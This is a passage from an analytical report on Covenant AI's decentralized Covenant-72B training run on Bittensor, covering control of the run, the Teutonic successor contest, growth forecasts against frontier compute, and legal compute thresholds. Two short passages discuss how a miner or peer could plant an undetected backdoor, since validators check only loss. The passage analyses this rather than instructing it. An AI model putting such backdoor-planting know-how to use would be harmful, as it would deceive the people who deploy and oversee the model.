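| Training software and scoring rules | Covenant AI, though peers could modify their own software |
| Learning rate and length of the run | Covenant AI |
| Which updates entered the model | The validator with the most stake, using Covenant AI's rules |
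| Storage for the updates | Cloudflare |
| TAO paid to the subnet | Coin buyers and sellers, under a formula that Bittensor's upgrades could change |
| Share of miners' rewards burned | Covenant AI, as the subnet's owner |
| Fine-tuning and release | Covenant AI |

The main gap in this list is who operated the leading validator. Covenant AI maintained the validator's software, but someone else may have run the machine or owned the stake behind it. If Covenant AI or a close partner controlled the validator, one group made nearly every decision about the model. Otherwise, an independent party could have kept any peer's work out of the model.

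Other parties besides Cloudflare could have stopped the run. Covenant AI could have ended it by withdrawing the training text or changing the rules. The triumvirate could have made the work unprofitable by changing the payment system. The peers could have stopped the run by leaving together, but it would have mattered little if any one of them had left.

The "no gatekeeping" that The TAO Daily praised applied only to joining the run. Covenant AI directed the project, and peers contributed much as freelancers would, with no vote on the training text, the schedule or the release.

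Unlike employees of an ordinary AI company, peers who were unhappy with Covenant AI's decisions could have copied the model and continued elsewhere, because the software and weights were public. They would have needed new storage, a validator and a way to pay for the computing, and persuading enough other peers to move might have been harder still. Even so, the possibility limited what Covenant AI could do with its authority.

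### Subnet 3 after Covenant AI

The departure tested this. BlockEden.xyz reports that miners restarted all three of Covenant AI's subnets from the public code, without a central operator, and suggests that this supports Bittensor's claim to be decentralized. But Subnet 3, at least, seems to have come under new management. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* (2026) describes the subnet's new system as Steeves's own "complete rebuild". Steeves, a co-founder, replaced a departing critic's project within days, so he still has a lot of influence, even if he used no special powers.

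In the new system, Teutonic, miners compete to produce the best model, whereas Covenant's peers all contributed to one model. Challengers submit models with the same design as the current champion, and validators test them on 10,000 samples of text. The model with the lowest loss becomes the champion, and its miner earns all of the subnet's rewards until another model beats it. The first champion, on 13 April, had 0.9 billion parameters and used the design of Google's Gemma 3.

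A contest like this doesn't require miners to exchange updates quickly, because a challenger can train its entire model in one place. It would therefore be a poor test of whether strangers can train a large model together over the internet. It may also make backdoors easier to plant. The winner supplies every parameter, so other miners' work doesn't dilute a hidden change, and the validators still measure only the loss.

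Steeves promised a model with a trillion parameters, which Subnet 3 planned to train in the second half of May. Training a model of that size with an ordinary design on as much text as Covenant-72B used would take nearly 14 times as much computing, or between three and a half and five and a half years at the speed of the Covenant run. A mixture-of-experts design could reduce this considerably, but finishing in a few weeks would still have needed far more hardware than Covenant AI ever attracted.

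It is unclear whether the trillion-parameter run ever started. Articles from around June describe much smaller projects. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again* mentions a 10-billion-parameter design meant for long memory and reasoning, and TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* covers a model that reuses the same layers several times for each token. The subnet did finish a model with about a seventh of Covenant-72B's parameters, which Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* attributes to the open competition.

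Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that around late May, Jon Durbin of Chutes, a different subnet, showed decentralized training of a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines connected over the internet. That model is larger than 0G's, which had 107 billion parameters, so 0G's record lasted less than a year. Like 0G's experiment, Durbin's demonstrated a method and didn't produce a finished model.

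### What Bittensor changed

Bittensor's first response to the dispute was aimed at founders who sell suddenly. A proposal called Conviction, published on 20 April, has a subnet's owner lock up coins for months or years in return for a score that determines voting power and ownership. The score falls over time unless the owner locks up more. Investors can see when an owner is preparing to leave, and someone with a stronger commitment can take over the subnet. BlockEden.xyz repeats a report that Dare drafted the proposal before he left. The system went live around late May, according to Victor.

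Conviction would have given Covenant AI's investors some warning, although Gaspar notes that an owner might still find a private buyer for locked coins. It does nothing about the triumvirate and may even concentrate power further, since the people who can afford to lock up the most coins gain the most control. Durbin offered other teams a different safeguard. According to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*, Chutes, which has no chief executive, keeps its funds in an automated contract that pays team members from the returns, so no founder can simply take the money and leave.

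The plans for the triumvirate were more ambitious. In TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, from around May, Steeves says governance will move onto the blockchain over the summer and the Opentensor Foundation will then dissolve. If leading validators and subnet operators take over, the distribution of stake will matter even more, because it will help decide who writes the rules as well as who gets paid. No clear record shows that either step had happened by December 2026.

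Covenant AI said in April that it would continue decentralized training outside Bittensor and announce new projects soon. Steeves alleged that Dare was trying to use Templar's success to raise money. The company's researchers published the expanded SparseLoCo tests in July, but it doesn't appear to have released a successor to Covenant-72B or started another open run. Outside Bittensor, the company would need another way to pay contributors, and it may have trouble reaching many of the people who supplied the GPUs because they were anonymous.

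## Judging the distance to the largest models, and what follows for rules on computing power

Covenant-72B took an estimated 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to pre-train. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 1,000 times as much. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a newer New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 2,000 times Covenant-72B's total. It is unclear who made that estimate.

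At the pace of the Covenant run, training Grok 4 would take about 260 years without interruptions. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can perform about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second, so in principle it could do all of Covenant-72B's arithmetic in 27 minutes. The largest data center now known, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, while Covenant's usual 160 B200s are equivalent to fewer than 400 H100s.

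The difference in spending is just as large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend the estimated cost of 91 days of Covenant's GPUs, $2.1 million to $6.1 million, in about 30 to 80 minutes.

### The twentyfold growth rate

Supporters of decentralized training reply that the gap is closing fast. BlockEden.xyz writes that decentralized training's computing power is growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest centralized runs. It credits the figure to Clark's newsletter, but the figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis published in December 2025. Clark's item on Covenant-72B doesn't include it and only refers readers to an earlier issue that discussed Epoch AI's work.

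Epoch AI looked at more than 100 papers and found that decentralized training projects had grown 600,000-fold in computing since 2020. If they kept growing 20-fold a year and the largest runs fivefold, they would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. The calculation is:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(decentralized growth ÷ growth of the largest runs)

At these rates the gap shrinks fourfold a year, so a gap of about 2,000 times would close in about five and a half years. A starting gap of that size fits the data Epoch AI had, in which Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much computing power as the Consilience run.

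The result depends heavily on the 20. Growth of 600,000-fold works out at 20-fold a year over about four and a half years, but only 14-fold over five. And much of that growth came from a tiny base. The recent large runs give a lower rate: INTELLECT-1 finished in late 2024 with 0.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Covenant-72B finished a little over a year later with eight times as much, which is growth of six- or sevenfold a year. Here is how long it would take to close a 2,000-fold gap at different rates:

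| Yearly growth, decentralized | Yearly growth, largest runs | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 20× | 4× | 4.7 |
| 20× | 5× | 5.5 |
| 20× | 6× | 6.3 |
| 14× | 5× | 7.4 |
| 10× | 5× | 11 |
| 7× | 5× | 23 |
| 6× | 5× | 42 |

Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs grow between fourfold and sixfold, and the first three rows cover that range. The uncertainty has little effect on the answer as long as decentralized training grows 20-fold. When the two rates are close, small changes in either one shift the answer by decades.

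Two runs are also weak evidence for a growth rate. One big new run could restore the old trend, but none seems to have finished since. At 20-fold growth a year, the record should have reached 6 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026. Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B, the notable internet runs of 2026, both used far less computing than Covenant-72B.

The growth rate of the largest training runs is also uncertain. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that they had grown fivefold a year on average since 2020. If that rate had held since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run would now be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Either growth has been slower since then, or companies have larger runs that outsiders can't estimate.

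### Bandwidth, sites and chips

Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to be the main obstacle. It calculates that a run like INTELLECT-1 could train a model eight times larger by sending only a quarter of the entries, at 4 bits each. Under the common "Chinchilla" rule, developers increase the training text in proportion to the model, so a model eight times larger takes 64 times the computing. Sending some of the data while the computation continues could allow another fourfold increase in computing. Together these steps would raise INTELLECT-1's 0.6 × 10²³ FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵. Grok 4 took more than 30 times that amount.

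Covenant AI built a model seven times larger than INTELLECT-1 but trained it on about the same amount of text, so the total computation rose only eightfold. Following the Chinchilla rule would have required about a 50-fold increase, and therefore many more peers or a much longer run.

When training is split across more sites, each with its own copy of the model, the same amount of computing produces less learning. Epoch AI cites tests of DiLoCo in which going from one copy to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computing. If that trend held up to 10,000 copies, training would need six times as much computing for the same result. For Covenant's average of 17 peers, it would need about 1.7 times as much, so Covenant-72B would have learned about as much as a data-center run of 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. This is a rough guess, since Covenant used SparseLoCo, which may lose more or less than DiLoCo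 does.

Matching the computing used to train Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 13,000 peers like Covenant's, before counting this penalty. If every peer still downloaded every other peer's 2 GB file, each would fetch about 26 TB per round. So Epoch AI's optimism about bandwidth depends on developers finding a better way to combine updates from thousands of sites.

Its bigger doubt is whether anyone could assemble that many chips outside the large companies. Plenty of chips exist, and Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced AI developers together use less than half of the world's AI computing. But five companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold about 71% of the total, and they have paying customers for it.

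Epoch AI used two precedents to estimate how much computing power a decentralized network might attract. Folding@home, the volunteer project that Huang compared Covenant's run to, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a gigawatt data center and a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times more computation. It thinks this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate.

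The last step looks wrong. At 20-fold a year, growing 50-fold takes 16 months and growing 5,000-fold takes less than three years. Three to six years is right for growth of fourfold a year, the rate at which the gap was supposed to shrink. Unless cheaper chips raise the ceiling in the meantime, decentralized training would reach it well before the five and a half years were up.

Epoch AI's figure for the speed of Templar's network also seems wrong. Epoch AI puts it at 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, 300 times less than the Fairwater site, but at that speed the whole Covenant run would have taken six days. The length of the run's rounds implies about 9 × 10¹⁶, which also fits Epoch AI's own range of 30 to 3,000. The network was therefore more than 3,000 times slower than Fairwater.

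Both corrections strengthen Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralized training won't catch up this decade. The analysis isn't hostile to the field, and Eugene Belilovsky, a co-author of the Covenant-72B report, commented on a draft.

### Who gets to build a large model

Clark thinks distributed training matters anyway because, if it catches up, it could change the "political economy of AI" by moving the frontier from a few "compute singletons", such as OpenAI and his own company, Anthropic, to a larger group that pools its machines. He says Covenant-72B is a long way from catching up. He can also imagine a more modest outcome where many of the models on people's own devices come from distributed training while the cloud mostly runs proprietary ones.

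Covenant's peers together trained a model that few of them could have trained alone, but renting their machines would have cost about three times as much as one efficiently used cluster. Covenant AI paid contributors with newly issued coins, so it didn't have to raise the money for a cluster. This changes who can start a large run, but only for as long as people want to buy the coins. Each contributor still needed eight B200 GPUs.

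Training at this scale was also not limited to a handful of companies. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, before the Covenant run began.

For most people who want a strong model, downloading one is much easier than training one. Even 0G built its released model on Alibaba's Qwen. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Chinese models, many of which are free to download, have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

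The US order that suspended access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 is a concrete example for the case for decentralized AI. It showed that people who use a model on a company's servers can lose it through a government decision they have no say in. Downloading a model's weights already protects against that. Decentralized training would add protection if companies stopped giving away strong models, because users could keep making new ones. But the training run would have to survive a government order, and either Covenant AI or Cloudflare could have stopped the Covenant run.

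The AI Alliance's Project Tapestry is an attempt to share the work of training without a blockchain. The institutions in the Alliance's September 2026 collaboration have a reason other than pay to take part, because the shared model learns from data that the other institutions would not hand over. They also know each other, so they have less need for a system like Gauntlet. However, strangers can't simply join, and a network of universities and public bodies won't easily find 100,000 GPUs either.

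### Where the run stands against legal thresholds

Several laws use training FLOP to identify which models need extra attention. Training FLOP doesn't measure what a model can do, but developers can estimate the figure before training ends.

| Threshold or model | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| EU: indication that a model is general-purpose | 10²³ | 4.8 times lower |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | |
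| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 21 times higher |
| California and New York: frontier model | 10²⁶ | 208 times higher |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 1,000 times higher |

The uncertainty about Covenant's token count makes no difference here, because the total is only about 6.9 × 10²³ operations even when it includes the computing behind the rejected updates.

The lowest threshold comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act. They treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Covenant-72B meets both criteria, so whoever provides it in the EU would have to publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. The Act exempts open-source models from some of the other paperwork, and Covenant-72B's Apache licence probably qualifies it for that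 exemption.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The exemptions for open-source models no longer apply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

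These thresholds are fixed while the largest runs keep growing, so decentralized training could cross them without getting any closer to the frontier. If it grew sixfold a year from Covenant-72B, it would reach 10²⁵ floating-point operations in about 20 months, in the second half of 2027, and 10²⁶ around the start of 2029. At Covenant-72B's lowest estimated cost per operation, a 10²⁵ run would need about $44 million of rented GPUs. That is a lot for a crypto project but not absurd, given that Covenant AI's coin sale raised about $10 million.

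Lawmakers may have moved the thresholds by then. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and argued that regulators would have to either handle that many models or raise the thresholds. Raising them would keep decentralized runs outside these rules for longer.

### Who counts as the developer

Nobody knows who most of Covenant's contributors were, but this is a limited obstacle to applying the law. Under the AI Act, a model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. When several parties build a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator, according to the Commission's guidelines. The test in California's law is who trained the model or "initiated" its training.

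Covenant AI fits all of these descriptions. It started and directed the run and published the result under its own name. In its progress post, Templar calls the run "our first large-scale 72B LLM training run". The peers were closer to suppliers of computing power, and a cloud company isn't expected to answer for every model its customers train.

Even so, Covenant AI might struggle to meet some of the duties. It can list the text it assigned, but Gauntlet by design let peers change how they trained, and some may have used other text as well. If a peer planted a backdoor, Covenant AI would be responsible for the model and would have little chance of finding out who did it.

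Responsibility is harder to assign when no organization like Covenant AI is behind the model. In Teutonic, the contest that replaced the Covenant run on Subnet 3, an anonymous miner can train the winning model alone. The miner developed the model, but the subnet's operator arguably had it developed. If the operator publishes it under the subnet's name, the EU definition points to the operator. If the miner uploads it and nobody claims it, a regulator may be unable to find anyone responsible.

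*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper from a workshop on technical AI governance, distinguishes large companies' multi-site runs from community runs with no central control. A company that spreads its training over several sites hardly changes a regulator's job, because each site would still be enormous and the regulator could still identify and locate the company. Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers before they resort to multi-site training.

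Community runs are harder to regulate through computing power, because much of the thinking behind that approach assumes that large-scale training happens in a few places that are easy to detect. Epoch AI concludes that, because of decentralized projects, regulators may be able to enforce such rules for the largest models but not for smaller ones that people can train elsewhere. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that decentralized runs could be harder to detect and shut down, but argues that export controls on chips would still be useful. Covenant's run supports the argument for export controls, since every peer needed the kind of advanced chip whose export the United States already restricts.

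The Covenant run falls between the paper's two categories, because it used strangers' machines but had a company in charge. A rule that held the organizer responsible would have covered the run from the first day, whoever the contributors were.
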